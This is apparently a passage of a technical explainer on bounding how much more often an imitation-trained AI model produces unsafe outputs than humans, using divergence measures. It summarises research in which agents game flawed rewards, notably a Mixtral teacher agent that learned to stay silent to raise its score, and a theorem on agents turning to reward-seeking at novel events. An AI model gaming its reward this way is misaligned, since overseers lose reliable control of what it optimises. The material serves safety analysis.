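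The safety argument should be based on the faster growth. In the running example, the probability that at least one of 300 outputs is unsafe is 3 × 10⁻⁷ for human outputs and 0.95 for a model that puts its whole excess of 0.01 on U.

### How many outputs make a small difference detectable

The same growth helps evaluators. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that AI text remains detectable as long as its distribution differs at all from that of human text and someone can collect enough text from one source. Their example is a Twitter account, where a detector can use hundreds of posts to classify the account as human or bot.

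Their proof takes the event A with the largest gap between the sources. If a human output falls in A with probability p, a model output does so with probability p + δ. The detector counts how many of the n outputs fall in A and answers "AI" if the share is above p + δ/2. A standard inequality limits the chance that either source ends up on the wrong side of this threshold to exp(−nδ²/2), which gives:

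TV for n outputs ≥ 1 − 2 exp(−nδ²/2)

For any two sources with δ = 0.01, about 73,800 outputs are enough to reach a distance of 0.95. Chakraborty and colleagues state that a detector requires on the order of 1/δ² samples, but their proof shows only that this many are sufficient. At the same δ, 300 are enough when the model produces outputs that humans never do.

They also tested the idea with a simple classifier based on word counts. Its AUROC rose from 0.73 on single texts to 0.97 on pairs of texts from the same source. This jump is too large to come from the extra text alone. If 0.73 had been the best possible score on single texts, TV would have been at most 0.46 for single texts and 0.71 for pairs, and no detector could have scored above 0.96 on pairs. Apart from sampling error, a better score must therefore have been possible on single texts.

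Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to texts that are not independent, such as real posts by one author. The more strongly the texts depend on each other, the more of them detection requires. With enough outputs, even a model that says "yes" one percentage point too often becomes easy to detect, but collecting more outputs does not make the model more dangerous.

### When each action changes the next situation

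When an AI agent steers a car or administers a server, each action changes the situation in which it has to choose the next one. The simplest way to train an imitator is behaviour cloning, in which it learns from recordings to predict what the demonstrator does in each situation. Recordings of a careful driver contain few examples of a car halfway off the road. If the imitator drifts there by mistake, it has to act in a situation it learned little about, and one error can lead to many more.

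*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much an imitator's errors can compound over a long task. Let ε be the imitator's error rate per action in situations that the demonstrator gets into. Over a task of T actions, the chance that the imitator makes an error while still in such situations is at most Tε. After that error, it might choose wrongly at every remaining step, for a total of at most T errors. The expected number of errors is therefore at most T²ε. For a task of 100 actions and an error rate of one in 10,000, the bound is one expected error per task. If each error had no effect on later ones, the average would be 0.01.

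The bound has the same form as the additive bound on expected loss. One factor of T comes from the distance for the whole task, which is at most Tε if ε is the average distance per action in the demonstrator's situations. The other comes from the largest possible loss, which is T errors. If a single unsafe event is the only concern, its probability exceeds the human rate by at most Tε. Compounding makes a task go worse after the first error without making that error more likely.

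Demonstrators can help by correcting the imitator in situations it has reached by itself. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a widely used method for this called DAgger. The imitator acts, the demonstrator gives its own choice of action for each situation that arises, and these choices are added to the imitator's training data. Imitators trained this way learned to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart from a human, and to play Super Mario Bros. from a planning program.

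Whether correction removes the extra factor of T depends on how much damage one wrong action can do if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. If this damage is small and does not grow with the length of the task, the total damage grows with Tε instead of T²ε. For example, a demonstrator can steer a car back after it drifts towards the kerb. Correction helps least with errors that the demonstrator cannot undo, such as losing a server's backups. Cohen and colleagues add that the earlier theory assumes the task can be restarted, as when a driving agent gets a new car after every crash.

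### When compounding is avoidable

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that compounding is partly a product of how researchers trained and analysed imitators. They study behaviour cloning with log loss, which penalises the imitator by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the demonstrator's action. Language models learn to predict text with the same loss. Suppose the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and the imitator chooses among N candidate policies after seeing m recorded tasks. With 95% confidence, its average shortfall in reward is at most:

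8R × ln(2N/0.05) / m

R is the largest total reward a task can earn. The length of the task does not appear in the bound. The proof uses the probability that the imitator and the demonstrator disagree at least once during a task, which is the same whichever of them is in control. The unfamiliar situations the imitator reaches therefore do not increase the bound.

The result holds only if one of the candidates matches the demonstrator exactly. The imitator must also use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, because otherwise ln N grows with the length of the task. If every step can earn a reward, R grows with the length too, and so does the shortfall. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the shortfall when the total reward was held fixed. The results for language generation were similar but less clear-cut.

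This is encouraging for ordinary performance, but it does not bring the guarantee near one in a billion. If the reward is 1 for a task without an unsafe event and 0 otherwise, the formula requires about 35 billion recorded tasks to limit the extra probability of an unsafe event to 10⁻⁹, even with only two candidate policies.

People also vary in what they do. For demonstrators who act partly at random, Foster and colleagues prove that the shortfall can shrink as slowly as 1/√m. If every step earns a reward, the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of the task's length, even if the learner can ask the demonstrator for advice. The 1/√m term depends on how much the demonstrator's total reward varies, so it matters less for an unsafe event that people almost never cause.

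Robots pose a harder problem because their actions are continuous. If a driver always turns the wheel by 10 degrees and the imitator always turns it by 10.000001 degrees, the difference is harmless, but the total variation distance is 1 because they never choose exactly the same action. An imitator can't be expected to achieve a small total variation distance here, so guarantees that assume one do not apply. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors with continuous actions can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This is possible even when the demonstrator is smooth and predictable and the system is stable, meaning that the effect of a small push dies away by itself.

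The proof uses two systems, each with a demonstrator that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The recorded demonstrations do not contain enough information to identify which system the imitator faces. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate the demonstrators poorly. An imitator that copies the demonstrations well destabilises one of the two systems, where its tiny errors grow at every step.

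The result covers imitators that respond smoothly to the current situation and whose random noise, if any, is the same in every situation. Simchowitz and colleagues found that more complex imitators do better. In their simulations, a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, accumulated less error than ordinary behaviour cloning. Committing to four or eight actions at a time reduced the error further. Ordinary cloning can also succeed if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. But if the system being controlled may be unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations avoids exponential growth in error in every case.

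### What an average over prompts can hide

The distance also depends on which prompts are used. Evaluators usually test a system on many prompts and report the average distance. A prompt type that makes up 10⁻⁴ of the prompts can add at most 10⁻⁴ to this average. So a system that always gives an unsafe answer on this type, but copies people perfectly on all other prompts, has an average distance of at most 10⁻⁴, a hundredth of the 0.01 in the running example.

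Markov's inequality limits how common such prompts can be. If the average distance is δ, then for any threshold t:

share of prompts with a distance of at least t ≤ δ/t

If a larger share had a distance of t or more, those prompts alone would push the average above δ. With δ = 0.01, the distance can be 0.1 or more on up to 10% of prompts, 0.5 or more on up to 2%, and 1 on up to 1%. A system reaches the 1% limit if it is unsafe on one prompt in a hundred and matches the human output distribution exactly on the rest.

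Averaging the outputs across prompts before measuring the distance hides even more. Suppose a server's owner asks for an old disk to be wiped half the time and for a new disk to be backed up the other half. Human administrators do as asked, while a faulty agent always does the other task. Both wipe a disk half the time, so the distance between their pooled actions is 0, although it is 1 for each request. The detector therefore has to see the request along with the action. More generally, *A homogenization principle for total variation* (Kontorovich, 2026) proves that, apart from a constant factor, n outputs, one from each of n different pairs of distributions, are at least as easy to tell apart as n outputs from the two averages. Evaluators who record which prompt led to each output therefore lose little detection accuracy and may gain a great deal.

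### Users who choose their prompts

A small average distance δ in a test limits the risk in use only if the prompts in use resemble those in the test. If no prompt becomes more than K times as common as it was in the test, the average distance in use is at most Kδ. With δ = 0.01 and K = 100, this bound is useless because it equals 1, the largest possible distance. A prompt type that made up one test prompt in 10,000 can easily become a hundred times as common when a news event makes a subject popular or a company builds a product around one kind of request.

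A user who wants an unsafe output can go much further and send only the prompts on which the system fails. In that case K has no useful limit, and the guarantee has to hold for every prompt separately:

P_M(U | prompt) ≤ P_H(U | prompt) + δ for every prompt

Random sampling can't establish this, because an evaluator needs about 30,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of including even one prompt of a type that occurs with frequency 10⁻⁴. Evaluators therefore have to search for failures deliberately, as attackers do. The human term also changes, since a prompt an attacker designs to deceive the system might deceive some people too.

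Even a guarantee that holds for every prompt gets weaker when a prompt is repeated. If a prompt leads to an unsafe answer 1% of the time, a user who sends it 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one. An attacker who can recognise the answer he wants needs only one success. A human expert who received the same suspicious request 300 times would probably notice, but a model with no memory of earlier conversations could not. Comparing the expert and the model on single answers leaves out this advantage.

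### A million uses

In the running example, P_H(U) = 10⁻⁹ and δ = 0.01 for each output. The expected number of unsafe outputs is the number of uses multiplied by the average probability, whether or not the uses are independent. For a million uses:

- at the human rate: 10⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 0.001
- at the additive ceiling: 10⁶ × (10⁻⁹ + 0.01) = about 10,000

On average, a thousand groups of a million human outputs would contain one unsafe output in total, while a single group of a million model outputs could contain 10,000.

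These figures assume that each use is one output. If each use is instead a task of 100 actions, and the distance of 0.01 applies to each action after every possible history, up to 63% of tasks could contain an unsafe action, or about 630,000 in a million. Chosen prompts can also raise the number. The system that fails only on a prompt type with frequency 10⁻⁴ would produce about 100 unsafe outputs in a million ordinary uses. If one use in a hundred came from someone who had learned of the weakness and exploited it, the number would be about 10,100.

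The expected number of failures can also be the same whether they come one at a time or all at once. If a million uses are independent and each has a 1% chance of an unsafe output, the total will almost certainly be within a few hundred of 10,000, and people may have time to notice the first failures and switch the system off. But copies of one model share weaknesses. If a widely used prompt or a faulty update had a 1% chance of making every copy fail, the expected number would still be 10,000, but all one million failures could happen before anyone could respond.

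## What KL divergence guarantees instead

Developers rarely train a language model by minimising its total variation distance from people. They usually work with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same output. When a one-in-a-billion output becomes a one-in-a-hundred output, the difference in probability is only 0.01 but the ratio is ten million, so KL can be much more sensitive to new unsafe behaviour. How sensitive it is depends on which distribution's outputs the average covers:

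forward KL = KL(P_H‖P_M) = Σ P_H(x) × ln(P_H(x)/P_M(x))

reverse KL = KL(P_M‖P_H) = Σ P_M(x) × ln(P_M(x)/P_H(x))

Both are zero for identical distributions and have no upper limit. They are measured in nats when computed with the natural logarithm, ln. In the disk example, the two models have the same total variation distance from the human administrators, but their KL divergences differ.

| Model | TV | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
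|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (wipes the disk 10% of the time) | 0.1 | 0.112 | infinite |
| Model 2 (compresses the logs too often) | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.026 |

Model 2 only makes a common human answer more common. Model 1 assigns probability 0.1 to an order that humans never give, so its reverse KL is infinite. However, neither direction of KL measures harm. Model 1's row in the table would be the same if it told a harmless joke that no administrator tells instead of wiping the disk.

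### Where each direction occurs

Imitation training reduces forward KL. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026), a robotics paper, calls forward KL the popular choice for imitation learning and notes that minimising it is equivalent to maximising the log likelihood of the demonstrator's actions. Language models that learn to predict human text by minimising log loss are also minimising forward KL.

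Reinforcement learning often uses reverse KL as a penalty. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a 2026 course on post-training, gives the usual objective:

average reward − β × KL(policy‖reference)

The policy is the model in training, the reference is typically a copy of it from before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Under the policy that maximises this objective, each output's probability is its reference probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one.

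Suppose the reference copies the trusted humans exactly, and they produce an unsafe output once in a billion times, but a faulty reward gives 1 to unsafe outputs and 0 to all others. With β = 0.05, the value that Lambert reports for one open-source training program, the best policy for this penalized reward raises the odds of an unsafe output by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, which makes about a third of its outputs unsafe. So a penalty alone guarantees little, and a guarantee has to start from the finished policy's actual divergence.

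### The exact bound on an unsafe event

Write h for P_H(U) and m for P_M(U). Sorting all outputs into two groups, unsafe and safe, can't increase either divergence. This follows from the log-sum inequality, which Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, prove for a whole family of divergences. Therefore:

forward KL ≥ h ln(h/m) + (1 − h) ln((1 − h)/(1 − m))

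reverse KL ≥ m ln(m/h) + (1 − m) ln((1 − m)/(1 − h))

A model meets both with equality if it multiplies the probability of every unsafe output by m/h and the probability of every safe output by (1 − m)/(1 − h). The largest m that satisfies the inequality is therefore the exact maximum for a given divergence, and only further assumptions could lower it.

Pinsker's inequality gives a quicker but looser answer. It limits total variation distance by KL in either direction:

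TV ≤ √(KL/2)

At a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, TV is at most 0.071, and the best detector is right at most 53.5% of the time on an equal mix of human and AI outputs. Pinsker's inequality gives the same bound for every event, and that bound is nearly exact for events that humans produce half the time. The two-outcome bounds are much lower than Pinsker's for the rare event in the running example, where h = 10⁻⁹.

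| What the limit of 0.01 nats applies to | Ceiling on P_M(U) | Multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Either direction, by Pinsker's inequality | 0.071 | 71 million |
| Forward KL, exact | 0.00995 | 10 million |
| Reverse KL, exact | 0.00079 | 790,000 |

Suppose a model is unsafe 1% of the time. Forward KL averages over human outputs, which are almost never unsafe, so it depends almost entirely on the safe outputs. The model makes each of these 1% less likely than humans do, which gives a forward KL of ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. Reverse KL averages over the model's outputs. Each unsafe output is ten million times as likely under the model as under the human distribution, a log ratio of ln(10⁷), or about 16 nats. Weighted by 1%, this contributes 0.16 nats, and a small correction for the safe outputs brings the reverse KL to 0.15 nats, fifteen times the forward KL. If humans never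 produced unsafe outputs, the forward KL would still be 0.01 nats, but the reverse KL would be infinite.

Reverse KL is therefore the better safeguard, but its ceiling on P_M(U) falls only slowly as the event becomes rarer in human text, because the dependence is logarithmic. At a reverse KL of 0.01 nats, reducing the human probability a thousandfold, to 10⁻¹², lowers the ceiling only from 0.00079 to 0.00052. To guarantee that P_M(U) stays below 10⁻⁸ in the running example, the reverse KL would have to be below 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ nats.

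### Two good answers and a bad average

Ke and colleagues give an example in which the direction of the KL divergence affects whether a robot hits a tree. Demonstrators steer around the tree, half the time to the left and half to the right. The imitator can only choose one central direction and vary around it by a fixed amount. If it always turns left, it gives almost no probability to the demonstrators' right turns, so its forward KL is very large. Aiming between the two gives some probability to both turns, so training on forward KL favours a policy that often crashes into the tree. Reverse KL is low for a policy that always turns left, because demonstrators also turn left, and very high for one that drives where no demonstrator went.

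Their smallest experiment has three actions. The expert chooses a and b equally often and never chooses c. The imitator must pick one of three policies: always a, always b, or a mixture of all three actions. Suppose the mixture chooses a and b 5% of the time each and c the other 90%. Its forward KL is 2.3 nats, while the forward KL of "always a" is infinite because it never chooses b. Minimising forward KL therefore selects the mixture, which is wrong 90% of the time. The reverse KL of "always a" is 0.69 nats, while the mixture's is infinite because it sometimes chooses c. In a small grid with an undesirable centre square, the forward-KL optimum again fell between the expert's two routes, while the reverse-KL optimum followed one of them.

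"Always a" is at a total variation distance of 0.5 from the expert, so a detector would easily recognise it. It is still safe, because it only does things the expert also does. A system can drop human habits, including good ones such as asking the owner before deleting files, with only a small increase in reverse KL.

The crash also depends on an imitator that can't represent two separate choices. A language model can give high probability to several different answers and low probability to everything in between, and Lambert warns against applying intuitions from single-peaked policies to language models. But however flexible the model is, forward KL penalises a new unsafe output only through the probability that output takes away from human outputs.

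### How KL adds up over tokens

The KL divergence for a whole answer equals the expected sum of the divergences for its tokens, each given the text before it. The expectation is over human-written text for forward KL and model-written text for reverse KL. Because the divergences add up, a limit that looks strict for one token can be loose for a whole answer. The table shows the ceilings on P_M(U) when the average divergence is 0.01 nats per token and humans produce an unsafe answer once in a billion answers.

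| Tokens in the answer | Total KL in nats | Ceiling from forward KL | Ceiling from reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00995 | 0.00079 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.0068 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.059 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.52 |

At 1,000 tokens, a reverse KL of 0.01 nats per token allows a one-in-a-billion event to occur about half the time. At about 2,070 tokens, it allows the event to occur every time, because always producing an event of probability h requires a total reverse KL of at least ln(1/h), which is 20.7 nats for h = 10⁻⁹. To guarantee that P_M(U) is at most 10⁻⁸ for a 1,000-token answer, the reverse KL would have to average no more than about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ nats per token.

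A model can match people on nearly every token and still diverge sharply on the few that decide what the answer recommends. A contributor to the online discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suspects that, for this kind of reason, the KL penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans. The model might write long, beautiful paragraphs whose natural conclusion is that it should cheat on its reward. The arithmetic supports this suspicion. Choosing an unusual plan may add a large penalty, but once the plan is in the text, the sentences that follow from it are ordinary continuations and add little.

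### What can be measured

An imitator's average log loss on human text splits into two parts:

log loss = forward KL + entropy of human text

Entropy is the unpredictability that would remain even if someone knew P_H exactly. An evaluator can measure the model's log loss on human text it has not seen, but does not know the entropy. The evaluator therefore needs a lower bound on the entropy to turn the loss into an upper bound on forward KL. If the loss is 2.00 nats per token, a lower bound of 1.99 on the entropy would limit forward KL to 0.01 nats per token, while a lower bound of 1.50 would limit it only to 0.50.

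Other models can't supply that lower bound, because a model's log loss is never below the entropy, apart from sampling error. If a better model reaches a loss of 1.90, the entropy is at most 1.90 and the first model's forward KL is at least 0.10. Finding a better predictor can prove that a model is far from people, as finding a better detector can, but failing to find one does not prove that the model is close. The exception is a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation and has a finite set of actions. The entropy is then zero, so the log loss equals the forward KL.

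Even if we had an estimate of the entropy, it would have to be very precise. If an imitator copies humans except for giving an unsafe answer 1% of the time, its loss is only about 0.01 nats per answer above the entropy, or 0.00001 nats per token if the answers are 1,000 tokens long.

Reverse KL is even harder to measure when the expert is a person. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) notes that a learner can evaluate forward KL from demonstrations but can't calculate reverse KL without access to the expert's policy. The learner would need the probability that the expert would do what the learner just did, and no human can report whether that probability is 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹². Ke and colleagues add that a finite set of samples can't give a tight upper bound on reverse KL without further assumptions. The samples can't rule out that the learner does something the expert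 never does, so the only safe upper bound is infinity.

Developers can measure reverse KL from a reference model by sampling text from the policy, computing its log probability under both models and averaging the difference. But this average doesn't reflect behaviour too rare to appear in the sample, and it measures the policy's distance from the reference model rather than from people.

### When the reference is itself an imitation

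Imitation training keeps KL(humans‖reference) small, and the penalty keeps KL(policy‖reference) small. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues prove that the policy still need not be close to the humans, because KL does not obey the triangle inequality. Ordinary distances do, so two towns that are each within a mile of a third are at most two miles apart.

Their counterexample uses three coins. The trusted coin never lands heads. The reference coin and the policy coin each land heads with a small probability, ε/2. The forward KL from the trusted coin to the reference is below ε, and the policy's divergence from the reference is zero. Yet KL(policy‖trusted) is infinite, because the policy coin sometimes lands heads and the trusted coin never does.

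In the running example, an imitator with a forward KL of 0.01 nats may be unsafe in almost 1% of its outputs. A policy that is unsafe every time then has a reverse KL of only 4.6 nats from the imitator, compared with 20.7 nats from the humans. A 10-nat limit relative to the imitator therefore allows the policy to be unsafe every time, while the same limit relative to the humans would hold it to about half the time. Any probability that the imitator wrongly gives to unsafe outputs lets an optimiser produce them more often within the same KL limit.

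### A theorem about novel situations

Cohen and colleagues then ask how much probability a very good imitator would give to reward-seeking behaviour that its human demonstrators never showed. Their imitator combines the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the demonstrators' actions. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more, and weight then shifts towards the programs that predict correctly. This ideal is called Solomonoff induction, and no computer can run it exactly. A second system, the agent, tries to maximise a flawed reward while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator small.

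The theorem concerns the moment when something happens for the first time in the system's history. The proof has four steps:

1. For every program in the imitator's collection there is a variant that behaves identically until the new event, then pursues the reward. Let Δ be the number of extra bits this takes. They describe the event, the reward and the level of reward to aim for, plus a fixed amount of code for planning.
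2. The variant starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
3. Up to the event, both have made the same predictions, so no amount of past data has changed the ratio of their weights.
4. When the event occurs, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is therefore on programs that now pursue the reward.

An agent that starts pursuing the reward at that point has a reverse KL from the imitator of at most Δ × ln 2 nats. It can get arbitrarily close to the maximum reward, although a more exact target may take more bits to describe. The bound does not depend on how carefully the humans behaved or how long the agent acts afterwards. The agent can imitate perfectly while it waits for something new, so it need not use any of its KL limit before then.

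More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and this happens very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the simplest unprecedented event in your last month with the simplest one in your second month of life, and point out that self-driving cars keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

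How much this matters in practice depends on Δ. If the extra program took 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats. The theorem would then not prove that the reward-seeking policy stays within a limit of 10 nats over the system's lifetime. A limit of 0.01 nats per token, however, adds up to 693 nats after 69,300 tokens. The danger also depends on two assumptions that are not part of the theorem: that near-maximal reward requires unsafe actions, such as seizing control of the reward, and that the agent is clever enough to find them. Real neural networks are not Solomonoff inductors, although Cohen and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever that networks generalise well because they approximate the same preference for short programs.

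### A total variation limit on a reward-seeking agent

Replacing KL with total variation distance would make matters worse. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that maximises its reward while staying within a fixed total variation distance of a base policy. They prove that the only actions it takes more often than the base policy does are optimal for the reward. This is true even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted humans.

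To prove this, suppose the agent had raised the probability of an action that was not optimal. It could move a little of the added probability to an optimal action. This would raise the expected reward without increasing the distance, so the expected reward can't already have been at its maximum.

An imitator's errors may be mostly harmless accidents, but an agent that maximises a flawed reward puts all its excess probability on the outputs with the highest reward. If those are unsafe, a total variation limit of 0.01 gives an unsafe rate of about 0.01. Moving probability to an output adds the same amount to the total variation distance whether humans produce that output daily or never. With a reverse KL limit, an output that is impossible for the base policy stays impossible, and moving probability to a rare output increases the divergence more than moving the same amount to a common one.

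### The teacher that learned to say nothing

To test part of their argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent built on Mixtral, an open language model from Mistral. The agent played a teacher in a conversation with a student, and the unmodified Mixtral model wrote the student's replies. After each reply, a separate program scored how positive the student sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

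The unmodified model also served as the reference. Instead of penalizing KL as usual, the researchers built a network that could not exceed a fixed total KL for the conversation. They trained three agents with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

The agents, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing, because the student then tends to say nothing too, and an empty reply counts as neutral, worth 0.5. The 20-nat agent used much of its limit early on to establish this pattern. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, the reference model predicted more, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more rewards into the conversation. The 10-nat agent could not keep the conversation completely silent, but it still used most of its limit trying.

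Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows the share of comparisons that the first-named agent won, with 95% margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the unmodified model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the unmodified model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
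| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

A limit of 10 nats allows an agent to always do something that the reference model does in only one of about 22,000 (e¹⁰) conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from the people who wrote the data than from the model that imitates them, which the failure of the triangle inequality allows. But this is a guess, because they did not search the data.

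They also retrained the agents on 512-token conversations with the same limits on total KL, which halved the average KL per token. Empty turns remained about as frequent with a limit of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A longer conversation leaves more room after the agent switches to empty turns, so a low average KL per token is poor evidence that behaviour has stayed normal. The researchers recommend monitoring total KL.

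The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can push an imitator into simple behaviour unlike a human's while keeping the KL divergence small. It does not test whether near-optimal plans are simple, as the theorem requires. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The behaviour in the experiment, silence in a chat, is also harmless. To prevent the imitator from being pushed this way, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which asks for help when its explanations of the human's behaviour conflict.

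In an online discussion of Cohen and colleagues' work, one reader raised a different objection, that staying close to human behaviour works only until you want the system to do something people can't. Another replied that if past rewards are a good enough guide to new situations, past normal behaviour probably is too. A third disagreed, because you can reward a cure for malaria without being able to recognise each step towards it as something a person might do. A fourth suggested checking that outputs look normal in summary as well as token by token. The silent teacher would probably fail such a check, but the commenter noted that someone would have to test whether odd behaviour generally produces improbable summaries.

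### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

A low reverse KL can also fail to limit the consequences of a faulty reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on people's judgements scores the outputs. They treat the score as the output's true value plus an error. Whether a low KL limits the consequences of that error depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is light-tailed if its extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly.

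If the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small reverse KL. For example, if the reference model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for large t, a policy can raise the probability of a reward above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵. This adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a reverse KL of about 0.0003 nats. Raising the probability of a reward above a billion from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻⁸ also adds at least 10, with a reverse KL of only about 0.0000004 nats.

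Kwa and colleagues prove that if those enormous rewards are errors, the average reward can grow without limit while the average true value ends up no higher than the reference model's. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation hasn't improved the outputs' true value, and the policy isn't necessarily dangerous. The bound on P_M(U) still holds, since the probability of the extreme outputs stays small. However, the same mathematics applies to harm. If the harm done by the reference model's outputs is heavy-tailed, a policy with almost no reverse KL can have an arbitrarily large expected harm.

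If a quantity has light tails under the reference distribution, a small reverse KL keeps its average close to the reference average, even if the quantity has no upper limit. A limit on total variation distance can't guarantee this. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise the average true value indefinitely.

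They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 30,000 random token sequences and of 16,000 texts by a chat model looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. A search for high-scoring sequences found only gibberish with modest scores. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a reverse KL of 13.35 nats and gain about 0.026 in average reward. This is somewhat reassuring about those two models, but neither sampling nor a short search can establish what happens in the extreme tail.

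The assumption that errors are independent of true quality is more doubtful. Kwa and colleagues cite work by Leo Gao and colleagues in which optimising against small reward models eventually lowered the true quality of the outputs. Light-tailed, independent errors would not produce that result, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that outputs with large errors also tend to be bad. A bounded reward would prevent the heavy-tailed failure, but it can introduce other errors. For example, a trading agent with a capped reward has no incentive to limit losses beyond the cap.

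Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested a different remedy, replacing KL with higher-order Rényi divergences. These give more weight to large probability ratios and include a close relative of the chi-squared penalty. The paper proves that limiting such a divergence keeps the average reward finite for a class of heavy-tailed rewards. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with token sequences designed to fool the reward model, the higher-order penalties reduced the inflation of extreme rewards and kept the learned reward closer to the true one than KL did.

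### Penalties in current training

Leading language models are no longer all trained with a KL penalty relative to a base model, a practice Cohen and colleagues describe as universal. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up learning and that the recipes for Kimi K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. In TMax, an agent project he worked on, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version had none.

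He gives two reasons why this may be less reckless than it sounds. Many of these systems learn from tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, and that reward is much harder to exploit than a reward model's score. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs also tends to find solutions close to the starting model in KL divergence, even without a penalty. But this tendency doesn't guarantee that the divergence stays small, and a program that checks answers can have faults too.

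One recent method does limit total variation distance during training, in order to keep training stable. It excludes tokens on which the model being updated has moved too far from the slightly older copy that generated the text. Because the comparison is always with a recent copy, many small steps can still move the model far from both its original reference and the human distribution.

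## Bounds on the ratio of probabilities, and systems built to meet them

KL divergence averages the log ratio between two distributions, so a huge ratio on a rare output may hardly affect it. Max divergence is the largest log ratio:

D = the maximum, over all outputs x, of ln(P_M(x)/P_H(x))

A model with max divergence D gives no output more than e^D times its human probability. Adding this up over the outputs in U gives a multiplicative guarantee:

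P_M(U) ≤ e^D × P_H(U)

In the running example, a max divergence of 0.01 limits P_M(U) to 1.01 × 10⁻⁹. The factor e^D also limits the expected value of any nonnegative loss, so this bound, unlike the additive one, doesn't require the loss to have a maximum.

Max divergence also gives a tighter bound than reverse KL on the probability of an unsafe long output. If it is at most 0.01 nats for each token, whatever text came before, it is at most 10 nats for 1,000 tokens. The model can then produce an unsafe answer at most 22,000 times as often as humans do. If humans produce one with probability 10⁻⁹, the model's probability is at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. The same limits on reverse KL allow a probability of about one half.

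### Chi-squared and Rényi divergence

Chi-squared divergence is less strict than max divergence because it averages over outputs, but large ratios affect it far more than they affect KL:

χ² = Σ (P_M(x) − P_H(x))² / P_H(x)

Sorting the outputs into safe and unsafe ones can't increase it. Writing h for P_H(U) and m for P_M(U), this means that (m − h)²/(h(1 − h)) is at most χ², so:

P_M(U) ≤ h + √(χ² × h × (1 − h))

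With χ² = 0.01 and h = 10⁻⁹, the ceiling is about 3 × 10⁻⁶. It falls with the square root of the human rate, so an event a hundred times rarer among humans has a ceiling about ten times lower.

The Rényi divergences are a family that runs from reverse KL to max divergence. For any order α above 1:

D_α = (1/(α − 1)) × ln Σ P_M(x)^α × P_H(x)^(1−α)

As α approaches 1, this approaches reverse KL. At order 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), and as α grows it approaches max divergence. The usual event bound is:

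P_M(U) ≤ (e^(D_α) × P_H(U))^((α−1)/α)

The exponent is 0.5 at order 2 and 0.9 at order 10, so higher orders come closer to a true multiplicative guarantee. This formula is loose when the divergence is small. At order 2 and a divergence of 0.01, its ceiling is ten times that of the chi-squared formula.

The second column of the table gives the exact ceiling in the running example when each measure equals 0.01. The third column gives each measure's value for a harmless difference, where a model answers "yes" to a question 51% of the time and humans 50%.

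| Measure | Ceiling on P_M(U) at 0.01 | Value for 51% against 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Reverse KL | 0.00079 | 0.0002 |
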